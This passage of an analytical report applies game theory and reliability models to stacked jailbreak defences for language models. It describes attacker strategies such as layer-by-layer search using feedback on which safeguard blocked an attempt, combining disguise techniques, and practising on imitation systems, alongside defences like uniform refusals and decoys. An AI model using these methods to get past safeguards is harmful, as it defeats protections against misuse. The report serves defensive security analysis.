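In Blotto games, players add up their wins, but many attackers gain nothing from a second success. Kovenock and Roberson call a player who needs to win only one contest best-shot, and a player who needs to win them all weakest-link. In their example of terrorism, the defender is the weakest-link player, because the loss of one target may be enough for a spectacular attack. The same is true of other defenders with separate targets. In a stack of layers, the attacker is the weakest-link player, because it must get past every layer and the defender needs only one detection.

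Reversing the roles in Atkinson and Kress's formula shows how much this matters. The table gives the results when every effectiveness ratio is 1 and both sides divide their effort evenly (own calculations).

| Number of layers or targets | Attacker must beat all | Attacker must beat any one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

With separate targets, both sides also do best to put the most effort into the targets most likely to be broken, whereas in a stack they favour the layers most likely to stop an attack. The equilibrium shares for separate targets are proportional to α/(α + 1). For three products with ratios of 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 25%, 34% and 41%, and the attacker breaks at least one product with probability 0.97 (own arithmetic). The probability of getting through all three layers of a stack with the same ratios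 is 0.27. The usual advice to fix the weakest link is right for separate targets, though it can be wrong for a stack.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a defender who must hold every front, in a contest where effort reduces a player's payoff. Clark and Konrad find that having many fronts is a considerable disadvantage. With enough fronts, even a defender with an advantage at each one gains nothing on balance. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort. A developer has better options than surrender, since it can withdraw a product or restrict it to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

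### Whether to pick one target or try them all

Under the lottery rule, an attacker who needs only one success does better to spread effort across targets, because the first few hours at a fresh target add more than extra hours at one that has already had most of the budget. If three targets have ratios of 1 and the defence is even, an attacker who spreads evenly breaks at least one with probability 0.875, compared with 0.75 for an attacker who puts everything into a single target (own arithmetic).

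The auction rule reverses this advice. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, set out the weakest-link version of General Lotto, in which the defender must at least match the attacker's effort at every target. Define R = nA/B, the attacker's relative budget multiplied by the number of targets. The defender holds everything with probability

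1 − R/2 if R is at most 1, and 1/(2R) if R is larger.

If the attacker has 3 days, the developer has 10 and there is only one product, R is 0.3 and the attacker wins 15% of the time. With five products, R is 1.5 and the attacker wins 67% of the time. With ten, the attacker wins 83% of the time (own arithmetic). To keep the attacker's chances constant, the developer must increase its budget in proportion to the number of products.

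The attacker's best strategy in this game is to choose one target at random and put all its effort there. In the five-product example, that effort varies between 0 and 6 days and averages 3. The developer raises or lowers its effort on all the products together, because strong protection on four is useless if the fifth is weak. A third of the time it makes no effort at all, which allows a stronger defence the rest of the time (own arithmetic). No sensible company would do this, but the result shows how thin an even defence becomes when there are many places to guard.

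A jailbreaker's choice depends on how the chance of success grows with effort. Trying many targets is better if a few low-effort attempts have a fair chance of working on any of them, while staying with one target makes more sense if only sustained effort produces a breakthrough. The effort of starting on a new target also matters, but these formulas leave it out.

### Defences that cover several weak points

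In the models so far, effort at one target does nothing for the others. Kovenock and Roberson also consider "infrastructure investments", which raise the defence at every target at once. An output classifier that protects all of a company's products is a rough equivalent. If a unit of separate protection costs $10,000 per product, a shared defence for five products is worth buying if it costs less than $50,000 per unit (own arithmetic). The developer should use the shared defence for the level of protection that every product needs, and add separate protection where it wants more.

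A shared safeguard can also give all five products the same flaw, so one universal jailbreak might work on all of them. The attacker would then benefit from the shared infrastructure too, which makes the shared classifier a worse value than its price suggests.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn model defences that can work against several types of attack, but more effectively against some than others. Their attacker has a separate budget for each type and needs only one type to succeed. Suppose the attacker has 3 units for the first type and 1 for the second. The defender has 2 units of a specialist defence against the first type and 4 units of a second defence. If the second defence works only against the second type of attack, the defender stops both types with probability 0.29. If it also works against the first type at 80% effectiveness, the defender should use 45% of it against that type,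 which raises the probability to 0.38 (own arithmetic from their formula).

They prove this formula for two types of attack. For more types they prove only upper and lower limits, which were almost identical in a numerical test with five types. The paper reports no tests on real systems, but its general point matters for language models because one safeguard can often recognise attacks that its developer never specifically prepared for.

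### Attackers with many disguises

A single product can have many weak points, because an attacker can disguise the same harmful request in many ways. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an attacker and a defender of a language model. The attacker hides a harmful aim using one or more techniques, called skills, such as metaphor or a fictional setting. The defender screens both the prompt and the response, and has limited capacity to prepare for each combination of aim and skill.

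The game uses the following symbols:

- p(i) is the probability that the attacker's aim is i. It can also reflect how much the attacker values each aim.
- S is the set of techniques, and k is how many of them the attacker combines.
- S^(k) is the set of all combinations of k techniques, and |S^(k)| is the number of these combinations.
- c is the defender's total capacity, which is at most |S^(k)|.

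One unit of capacity, spent on one aim in one disguise, is enough to catch every attack of that kind. Half a unit catches half of them. The attacker knows how well the defender has covered each combination and picks the least defended one for the aim in question. If effort on one combination does nothing for any other, the attacker's equilibrium value is

1 − (c/|S^(k)|) × max p(i),

where max p(i) is the probability of the likeliest aim. This value is the probability that an attack gets through, averaged over the attacker's possible aims.

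The formula follows from the attacker's freedom to choose a disguise. For each aim, only the least defended disguise matters, so the defender should spread effort evenly across the disguises. Raising this minimum takes the same effort for every aim, so the defender benefits most from raising it for the most likely aim. In equilibrium, the defender therefore devotes its whole capacity to that aim and leaves all the others unprotected.

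Suppose there is one aim, 20 techniques and a defence capacity of 10. If the attacker uses one technique at a time, each technique gets half a unit of defence and the value is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. If the attacker combines two techniques, there are 190 possible pairs and the value rises to 1 − 10/190 = 0.947. With three techniques, there are 1,140 combinations and the value is 0.991. More aims also help the attacker. With ten equally likely aims and single techniques, the value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 (own arithmetic).

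Wu and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot solve the problem just by adding capacity, because the number of combinations grows much faster. A later version of the paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, repeats this point in its summary for general readers. The conclusion holds for the game as stated but depends heavily on the assumption that defences don't generalise.

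### How much the result depends on transfer

Wu and colleagues drop this assumption in their more general model. A fraction T of the effort on one combination carries over to another, and T can differ between pairs of combinations. The probability of catching an attack is the effort on its combination plus T times the effort on each of the others, up to a maximum of 1. Wu and colleagues call the formula without transfer a conservative case.

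Suppose 10% of the effort on each pair of techniques carries over to every other pair. A defender who spreads 10 units evenly over the 190 pairs puts 0.0526 into each. Each pair also gets 189 × 0.1 × 0.0526 = 0.995 from the others. The total is above 1, so the defender catches everything and the attacker's value falls from 0.947 to 0. The table gives the attacker's value for other rates of transfer, with one aim and a capacity of 10 (own calculations).

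| Effort that transfers | Single techniques (20) | Pairs (190) | Triples (1,140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With any uniform transfer T, adding more combinations eventually stops helping the attacker. The defender's 10 units give every combination a protection of at least 10 × T, however many combinations there are. When T is 5%, that minimum is 0.5, so the attacker's value cannot exceed 0.5.

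This optimistic result is also fragile. If 20 of the 190 pairs are so unusual that work on the other 170 doesn't help defend them, and work on them doesn't help defend the others, the attacker's value rises from 0 to 0.66 (own arithmetic). The attacker looks for the exceptions, so good generalisation on average may not help much. A developer needs to know how its safeguards perform on the disguises least like those used in training.

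The transfer formula also favours the defender by adding contributions together. Ten efforts that each give 10% protection against a new disguise add up to complete protection. If each effort were instead an independent 10% chance of catching the attack, together they would catch it with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65% (own arithmetic).

Wu and colleagues' experiments are some evidence against the version with no transfer. They attacked GPT-3.5, now an old model, with a filter on its prompts and responses. The share of prompts that got past the filter and drew a useful answer was 0.20 when the attacker could choose from two techniques, 0.31 with five and 0.45 with ten. Combining techniques in pairs raised it only to 0.50. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, for which the formula without transfer, fitted exactly to the 0.45, would predict about 0.88 (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough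 because the attacker found weak points only by testing, and because combining disguises may make answers less useful, as Wu and colleagues note.

The game also leaves out the attacker's budget. In the experiments, the attacker tested each combination with five prompts before concentrating on the weak points. Testing all 190 pairs this way would take 950 prompts for a single aim (own arithmetic), and an attacker with three accounts might well lose them all before finishing. Wu and colleagues also propose misleading the attacker about which combinations are weak, a defence that relies on the attacker learning from feedback.

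### A defender who commits first

In Wu and colleagues' game, the defender allocates its capacity before the attacker chooses a disguise. Stackelberg security games have the same order of moves, but the defender usually randomises its policy.

Suppose that a developer can again review, and so protect, only one product a day, but now has three, worth 6, 3 and 1 to both sides. If the developer always reviews the most valuable product, the attacker gains 3 by attacking the second. If the developer picks a product at random with equal odds, the attacker gains 6 × 2/3 = 4 on average by attacking the first. The developer does best by reviewing the first product two-thirds of the time, the second one-third of the time and the third never. The attacker then gains 2 on average from attacking either of the first two products, and only 1 from attacking the third (own arithmetic).

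When the two sides have different stakes, the defender can benefit from committing openly to a review policy. Suppose an attacker values each of two products at 1, but a breach costs the developer 10 on the first and 1 on the second. If both sides choose at the same time, the developer's average loss in equilibrium is 0.91. If the developer commits to reviewing the first product 51% of the time and the attacker can see this, the attacker targets the second, and the developer's average loss falls to 0.51 (own arithmetic). This works only if the attacker knows the policy, believes it and responds rationally.

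Calculations like these need a list of targets and the value of each to both sides. Kim and colleagues suggest treating fields such as coding, medicine and law as targets for evaluation and dividing a limited number of reviewers among them. Coding errors might be more frequent, for example, but medical ones more harmful. They acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate and can change quickly, and that language models have a vast, open-ended range of uses rather than a fixed list. Many tasks also combine several steps, and it isn't clear how to count these as targets.

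Errors in the estimated payoffs can increase the developer's losses. In the three-product example, suppose that the third product is really worth 4 to the attacker and that the developer loses 4 when an attack on it succeeds. A developer that leaves it unguarded because of its wrong estimate loses 4 every time, twice what it expected (own arithmetic). Kim and colleagues make a reasonable case for randomised reviews, but they don't derive a division of effort for any actual AI system.

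### A Stackelberg game within a conversation

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the idea to a single conversation. In each round, the defender commits to a response, and the attacker sees it and writes the next prompt. A jailbreak scores 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and any other outcome scores 0 for both. A defender who looks ahead may refuse a request that seems safe on its own because answering it would lead to a more dangerous one.

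These payoffs include no reward for helpful answers and no penalty for false refusals, so blocking every prompt is an optimal strategy for the defender. Han and Zhu don't propose this in practice. Their defence simulates possible attacks from the current point in the conversation, stores the prompts that would have worked and blocks new prompts that are close to them in meaning. They aim for a local equilibrium, in which an attacker can gain little by trying small variations.

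In tests on DeepSeek-V3, the defence reduced successful jailbreaks by the stronger of two automated attackers from 17.0 to 5.0 with a budget of 50 rounds, from 46.4 to 17.7 with 100 and from 79.0 to 39.4 with 200. These figures are averages over five runs. The reduction was 71% at the smallest budget and 50% at the largest (own arithmetic), so the protection weakened as the attacker got more queries, even though the defence was learning as well.

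At 100 rounds, the same defence reduced the stronger attacker's successes by 42% on Qwen-Plus, 35% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 20% on Llama-3.1-70B (own arithmetic for the last two). The simulated attacks used the same general search method as the test attackers, so an attacker who searches differently might do better. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence is well targeted, but they didn't test it on harmless requests or consider how to divide a fixed budget between it and other safeguards.

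## Models of repeated attempts and feedback

The automated attackers in Han and Zhu's tests had up to 200 rounds and could learn from each reply. Most of the other models discussed so far give the attacker a single attempt, or a search in which the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Real attackers usually learn something from a failure, and how much they learn can matter more than the number of layers.

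### Blind search and layer-by-layer search

Suppose a chat system has three layers, and one candidate attack in 100 gets through any given layer. If the layers fail independently, one candidate in 1,000,000 gets through all three. An attacker who sees only whether each candidate got through all three layers needs about 1,000,000 tries on average.

An attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt needs far fewer tries. They can find something that passes the first layer, keep it, and then look for something that passes the second. If there are three layers and each has a 1% pass probability, each layer takes 100 tries on average, so the whole search takes about 300 (own arithmetic). In general, if the pass probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, blind search takes 1/(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) tries on average, while layer-by-layer search takes 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃. The table gives the averages when every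 pass probability is 1% (own calculations).

| Layers | Blind search | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

Adding a fourth layer makes blind search take 100 times as long but adds only 100 tries to layer-by-layer search. Searching three layers without feedback takes as long as searching 10,000 layers when the attacker learns which layer blocked each attempt. With 1,000 queries against three layers, an attacker has about a 0.1% chance of success using blind search and a 99.7% chance using layer-by-layer search (own arithmetic).

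Feedback also helps the attacker divide their effort. If the pass probabilities are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, blind search still takes 1,000,000 tries on average, while layer-by-layer search takes 1,110, about 90% of them on the hardest layer (own arithmetic). The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which layer is hardest, because they stay at each one until something works.

### When the shortcut fails

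The figure of 300 holds only if the attacker learns which layer blocked each attempt and can combine partial solutions, and if those solutions don't interfere with each other.

Partial knowledge gives a result between the two extremes. If the attacker can tell when the first layer blocked an attempt but can't tell the second and third apart, they need an average of 100 tries to get past the first layer and another 10,000 to get past the other two. Making two layers indistinguishable therefore raises the average from 300 tries to 10,100 (own arithmetic).

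The second condition fails if an attack has no separable parts. An attacker who finds a wording that passes the input filter may be unable to change the rest of it without losing what made it pass. Knowing which layer blocked an attempt then helps little, because the attacker must start again at the first layer with every new wording.

Changes aimed at a later layer can interfere with earlier solutions to varying degrees. Suppose each change leaves any given earlier solution working with probability s. The search then takes 100 + 100/s + 100/s² tries on average, which is 700 when s is 0.5 and 11,100 when s is 0.1. When s is 0.01, keeping an old solution is as unlikely as finding a new one, and the advantage over blind search disappears (own arithmetic). A developer therefore benefits when getting past one layer makes it harder to get past another, as can happen with a filter and a model when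 the request is heavily disguised.

Feedback also helps attackers little when a layer blocks almost every attempt. If each of three layers passes one attempt in a million, even searching layer by layer takes three million tries on average. This may be why the private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found no severe jailbreak, although OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt.

### Hiding which layer blocked

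McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *STACK* that success against an open test pipeline rose from 0% to 71% when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked an attempt, and was 33% without that knowledge. The rise from 0% to 71% doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the 0% comes from a different attack that did not adapt to the defence, and the 71% is the best of four runs. The direction of the result still agrees with the arithmetic.

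Developers can reveal less to attackers by making refusals look alike. McKenzie and colleagues suggest, for example, that when a classifier blocks a request, the protected model could write the refusal, so that it reads like any other. They also recommend hiding differences in timing. A system that stops at the first failed check replies sooner, and an attacker can measure this. Running every query through all the stages, even after one has flagged it, removes this difference.

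Both measures have drawbacks. A researcher with a harmless request learns less about why the system refused it and how to rephrase it. Running every stage on every query also takes more compute than a design like OpenAI's two-tier monitor. But in the three-layer example, hiding the feedback multiplies the attacker's work by more than 3,000 without making any layer better at detecting harm.

An attacker can partly avoid the problem by practising on an imitation of the system, where they can see what each layer does. If the solution for each of the three layers has a probability of 1/2 of working on the real system, independently of the others, the combination works one time in eight (own arithmetic). The attacker then needs only a handful of queries to the real system, so the developer has little chance to notice and ban the account. McKenzie and colleagues consider this harder to prevent.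 They advise developers to restrict access to their safeguards, avoid releasing close variants of them, and make them meaningfully different from anything an attacker could use as a substitute, for instance by training them on private data.

### Repeating an attempt at one layer

An attacker with no feedback can still benefit from trying again, since a language model's output varies between runs. The usual way to estimate this benefit is to take the average success rate per try and assume that tries are independent. This overestimates the benefit if some tasks are much harder than others.

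Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability 0.2 per try on half of the harmful tasks and never succeeds on the other half. After ten tries, the expected success rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 45% of tasks. Applying the average per-try rate of 0.1 to every task would give 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. The table shows how this gap grows with the number of tries (own calculations).

| Tries per task | Predicted from the average rate | Actual |
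|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

In this model, each failure makes it less likely that the task is one of the easier ones. After ten failures, that probability has fallen from 50% to about 10%, and the next attempt has a 2% chance of success, compared with 10% for a fresh task. An attacker who would be satisfied with any success should therefore try every task once before repeating any, provided that switching is free. An attacker who needs one particular answer cannot switch, and may use the whole budget on a task on which no attempt will succeed.

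This also makes test results hard to extrapolate. For Astra, Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a prompt-injection scenario. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, making 150 attempts at each would produce at least one success in about 59% of them. If instead 8.5% of scenarios were easy and the rest impossible, the figure would stay at 8.5% (own arithmetic). A developer needs to know how the successes are spread across scenarios to tell which case is closer to the truth.

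### Repeating one version or varying it

An attacker who tries again can resend the same input or change it. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a general argument for changing it, using a mathematical model of repeated sampling borrowed from the physics of glass.

For a given task, each version of the request has its own chance p of working. The chance that M repeats of a single version all fail is the average of (1 − p)ᴹ over the versions. The chance that M different versions, tried once each, all fail is the average of (1 − p), raised to the power M. The average of a power is never smaller than the power of the average, so repeating one version is at least as likely to fail as trying M different ones. Biroli states this as concavity, meaning that on a logarithmic scale each further repeat of a version adds no more than the one before.

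Suppose that half the versions of a request work with probability 0.2 and half never work. Ten repeats of one randomly chosen version succeed at least once 45% of the time, while ten different versions do so 65% of the time (own arithmetic). If the difficulty instead lies in the task, so that half of tasks fail in every version and the rest work with probability 0.2, varying the request doesn't help and the attacker's chance of success is 45% either way.

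The argument assumes that retrying a version takes as much effort as trying a new one. If preparing each new version instead takes 2 units of effort and each try takes 1, an attacker with 30 units can try ten versions once each, for a 65% chance of at least one success, or six versions three times each, for an 81% chance (own arithmetic). A few repeats are then worthwhile, although each further repeat still adds less.

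### Success over thousands of attempts

Biroli treats a model's resistance as a barrier that each attempt has some chance of crossing. At the standard setting for randomness in the model's output,

p = e^−(h + v),

where h is a barrier that belongs to the task and v is an extra barrier that differs at random between versions. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across tasks and versions for a given language model.

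Earlier researchers found that success seemed to follow a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts has the same proportional effect. Biroli finds no such fixed law. In his data, the exponent for the share of tasks that still resist rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. Doubling the attempts reduces the number of resisting tasks by 7% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 75% at an exponent of 2 (own arithmetic).

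Other researchers had reported that success speeds up again at much larger budgets. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test set. Once attempts have occasionally succeeded on even the hardest task in a set of 400, the end of the curve depends almost entirely on that task. A larger set would contain harder tasks, so the effect would appear only at larger budgets.

When he fitted the model to data from up to 100 versions of each task and extrapolated to 10,000, its estimates of the share still resisting were off by a factor of about 1.2. The best earlier method was off by 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on another (calculated here from his logarithmic errors). Such extrapolation is useful to a developer who can run only a short test but faces attackers with larger budgets.

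The evidence comes from small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments varied the requests using a method that requires access to the model's internals. The theory also covers only attempts that ignore the results of earlier ones, so it excludes attackers who use each reply to improve the next attempt. These attackers are probably more dangerous.

Which of two models better resists attack can depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suppose each attempt against one developer's model succeeds with probability 1% on every task. Against another developer's model, each attempt succeeds with probability 10% on half the tasks and 0.1% on the rest, which has the same average on a logarithmic scale. The second model is weaker than the first against an attacker with a small budget of attempts, but stronger against one with a large budget (own calculations).

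| Tries per task | Even resistance | Uneven resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 33% |
| 500 | 99% | 70% |

Biroli concludes that uneven barriers help against attackers with very large budgets but let some attacks succeed easily. This trade-off makes sense for a developer if the most dangerous tasks have the high barriers and the attacks that succeed easily are minor.

### Testing targets before choosing one

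In these examples the attacker learns by attacking. Sometimes they can also test a target before deciding whether to attack it. Sonin (2019), in *Bayesian Game of Locks, Bombs and Testing*, adds this step to a Colonel Blotto-type game. Sonin (2023), in *Symmetric Case of Locks, Bombs and Testing Model*, writes that the earlier literature did not include testing and traces the idea to a study of rebels in Afghanistan, who checked possible targets for weaknesses before choosing among them.

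The defender distributes a limited number of locks among several sites. A lock gives complete protection, and an attack on an unlocked site succeeds with some fixed probability. The attacker first tests every site. The test recognises a locked site with probability a and an unlocked one with probability b, and both sides know these probabilities. The attacker then uses the results and what they know about the defender's policy to distribute a limited number of attacks.

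The simplest case has two equally valuable sites, one lock and an attack that always succeeds at an unlocked site. The attacker's chance of success is (a + b)/2, which is 0.5 with useless tests (a and b both 0.5), the same as guessing, and 1 with perfect tests. If each test is right 80% of the time, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. In the remaining 32% the two sites look the same, so the attacker guesses and is right half the time, which brings the chance of success to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 (own arithmetic). Tests are free in the game, but these raise the chance of success by 0.3 over guessing, so it would be worth giving up as much as 30% of the prize to have them.

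An attacker with many attacks has to decide how far to trust the tests. Suppose that all the sites are equally valuable, an attack on an unlocked site works half the time, and a site that looked unlocked is three times as likely to be unlocked as one that looked locked. If a first attack on a site that looked locked is worth 1, a first attack on one that looked unlocked is worth 3, a second 1.5 and a third 0.75. The attacker should therefore plan two attacks on every site that looked unlocked, then one on every site that looked locked, and then return to the first group (own arithmetic). Sonin calls this the "fill and switch" rule. It is a compromise between concentrating attacks on the sites that looked unlocked and spreading them across all the sites, and it concentrates them more when the tests are more accurate.

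### How testing changes the defence

When the sites have different values, testing also changes what the defender should do. Sonin's two-site game exactly fits the earlier example of a developer with two products, where a successful attack was worth 3 on chat and 1 on coding. Without testing, the developer chooses at random which product to review, picking chat three-quarters of the time, and loses 0.75 on average.

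Suppose the attacker has a test that recognises a reviewed product 58% of the time and an unreviewed one 75% of the time, as in one of Sonin's examples. The developer's best policy is now to review chat 93% of the time, and its average loss rises to 0.93. If it kept to the three-in-four rule, it would lose 1.0 (own arithmetic). With perfect tests, the developer should always review chat and accept the loss of 1 on coding. The better the attacker's tests, the more often the developer should review the product that matters most.

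An attacker can also learn about one product by testing another. If the attacker knows that exactly one of three products is under review, and reliable tests of two find no review, then the third is the one under review. If the developer decides independently for each product, testing one gives no information about the others, and the attacker has to test them all.

Sonin's game assumes perfect locks, which is unrealistic for language models because no safeguard stops everything. He notes that a more general model could weaken this assumption. The game also leaves out that tests of a live system use up queries and may attract attention. Its defender learns nothing from the attacker's tests, but a real developer may be able to respond to a burst of suspicious probing before the main attack.

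With two equal sites, reducing both accuracies by ten percentage points also reduces the attacker's chance of success by ten points. A developer could therefore gain from making its products harder to test, even without changing the safeguards. Sonin mentions fake locks as a possible extension, along with locks that can't protect a site but distort the attacker's tests. Wu and colleagues propose something similar for language models.

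### Misleading the attacker

Take Wu and colleagues' basic game, without transfer of effort, and suppose that there are 20 equally likely aims, 190 pairs of techniques and a defence capacity of 10. The attacker's value is

1 − (10/190) × (1/20) = 0.997.

Wu and colleagues suggest showing the attacker false weak points. The system appears to accept a harmful request in a certain disguise but returns a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker concludes that the disguise works and concentrates on it. The defender now knows where the attack will come and needs only one unit of capacity per aim to stop it completely. Ten units cover 10 of the 20 aims, so the attacker's value falls to 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 (this report's calculation).

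For any whole-number capacity c, the new value is 1 minus the combined probability of the c most likely aims. This value no longer depends on the number of combinations, so if the attacker moved from pairs of techniques to triples, it would still be 0.5, and a capacity of 20 would reduce it to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the misled attacker never does better than in the basic game. They also report that the defence substantially reduced the performance of their own attack on every model they tried.

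### Recognising a false success

The result holds only if the attacker believes the false successes. Wu and colleagues argue that a fabricated answer would be hard to tell from an ordinary hallucination (confident but false output). This may be true of a single answer, but the attacker mainly needs to know whether the answer is useful, not why it fails.

Suppose the attacker recognises a decoy with probability d and then moves to a combination the defender has left open. In the example with 20 aims, the attacker's value becomes 0.5 + 0.5d. If they recognise half the decoys, it is 0.75 (own arithmetic).

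Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that d could be high. They scored their attacks by having a language model judge whether each answer would help with the hidden aim. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human experts 89% of the time and wrongly rated 12% of unhelpful answers as helpful. An attacker could use a similar judge. If decoys were as easy to recognise as those unhelpful answers, d would be 0.88 and the attacker's value 0.94 (own arithmetic). Deliberate decoys would probably be more convincing, because a false but detailed answer may look helpful to a judge that can't check the facts.

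Biroli found evidence for the opposite. He had people examine a sample of 500 outputs from one small model without seeing how two automated judges had rated them. Only 14% of the outputs that the first judge had flagged as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. An attacker who trusted the first judge would have collected about six false successes for every real one, even though no one was trying to deceive them. However, when both judges flagged an output, it was harmful 88% of the time, so adding a second judge removes much of the problem. The judges rated harm, which is not quite the same as usefulness to an attacker.

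How easily an attacker can check an answer also depends on what they want. Someone who asks for malicious code can often test it by running it. A person without training who asks for help with a pathogen may have no way to test the answer without laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and risky. Deception therefore looks most promising against the biological misuse that worries developers most, and less promising against cyber misuse. Checking takes time even for an attacker who recognises every decoy, so someone with one free weekend can't check many answers.

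Sonin's game suggests a further weakness of decoys. An attacker who knows that a test is wrong 80% of the time can reverse its results and do as well as with a test that is right 80% of the time. False results therefore mislead only an attacker who doesn't expect them. A test that is right half the time is useless even to an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Refusals that all look alike are uninformative in the same way, so they should keep more of their value than decoys after the developer's method becomes known.

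Decoys can also harm honest users, whom Wu and colleagues do not include in their payoffs. A biologist who gets a plausible false answer may act on it instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after a false refusal.

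## Experiments on stacked jailbreak defences

Most of the calculations so far assume that layers fail independently, or else merge layers that always fail together. Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. If two layers examine the same input, the probability that it gets past both is exactly

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second corrects it for the failure correlation φ. If each layer has a pass probability of 0.1 and φ is 0.43, the correction is 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.039, so 4.9% of attacks pass both layers, compared with 1% under the multiplication rule (own arithmetic). The second layer therefore stops about half of the attacks that pass the first, rather than nine in ten. The table gives the share of attacks that pass both layers for other values (own calculations).

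| Pass probability of each layer | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.43 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 36% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.44% | 1% |

The same correlation between layers increases the risk of joint failure much more when the layers are good. Compared with independent layers, a φ of 0.43 raises the probability of joint failure by less than half when each layer passes 50% of attacks, but makes it 44 times as high when each passes 1%.

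### Why separately built components fail together

Software engineers faced this problem earlier in multi-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer, so that the others can outvote one team's mistake. Engineers usually estimated the benefit by assuming that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

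Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. All the versions were right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed.

If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests (calculated here from the paper's test statistic). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

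Versions from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching doesn't explain the result. Part of the task was to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, but Knight and Leveson call these criticisms inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

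Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already put the idea of hard cases into mathematical form in 1985. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain their model. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x, and suppose that two programs fail independently on any particular input. The probability that both fail on x is then θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of joint failure is

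(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the programs fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts, even if their authors had nothing in common.

The same reasoning applies to layers and harmful requests. Suppose attacks on one request in five get past each layer half the time, and attacks on the other requests never do. Each layer then lets through 10% of attacks overall. The chance of passing both is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%, which gives a φ of 0.44 (own arithmetic). The layers share no flaw and are independent on any given request, but an attack that has passed the first must be on one of the vulnerable requests, so its chance of passing the second is 50% rather than the overall 10%.

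According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems in which three versions voted were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions in Knight and Leveson's data. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so a developer can infer little about any particular combination from the average.

### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to versions built by different methods. Each method has its own hard cases, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two patterns of difficulty. Covariance can be negative, so two components could in theory do better than if they failed independently. For example, if one layer lets through 20% of attacks about coding and none about biology, and another does the reverse, each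 lets through 10% of an even mixture, but no attack gets through both (own arithmetic). Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system, but they think using different methods should usually help.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies this work to deliberate attacks. Its main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair.

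Suppose two types of attack are equally common. Detectors A and B each miss 10% of the first type and 30% of the second, or 20% overall. Detector C misses 50% of the first type and 10% of the second, or 30% overall. If failures are independent within each type, A and B together miss 5% of attacks, while A and C together miss 4% (own arithmetic). C is the worst detector overall, but it is good at catching the attacks that A tends to miss. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

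Littlewood and Strigini also note that attackers control the mix of attacks. An attacker who learned to use only the second type would get past A and B 9% of the time. Against A and C, the best single type is the first, which works 5% of the time (own arithmetic). Tests on an average mixture would show only a small difference between the pairs. They therefore want developers to report detection rates for each type of attack.

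Their discussion of duplicate servers resembles the earlier distinction between effort that an attacker must divide and effort that works everywhere. If each server has its own password, the attacker must obtain each one separately, but a defect that all the servers share lets the attacker into every server with little extra effort.

### Seven safeguards around an older model

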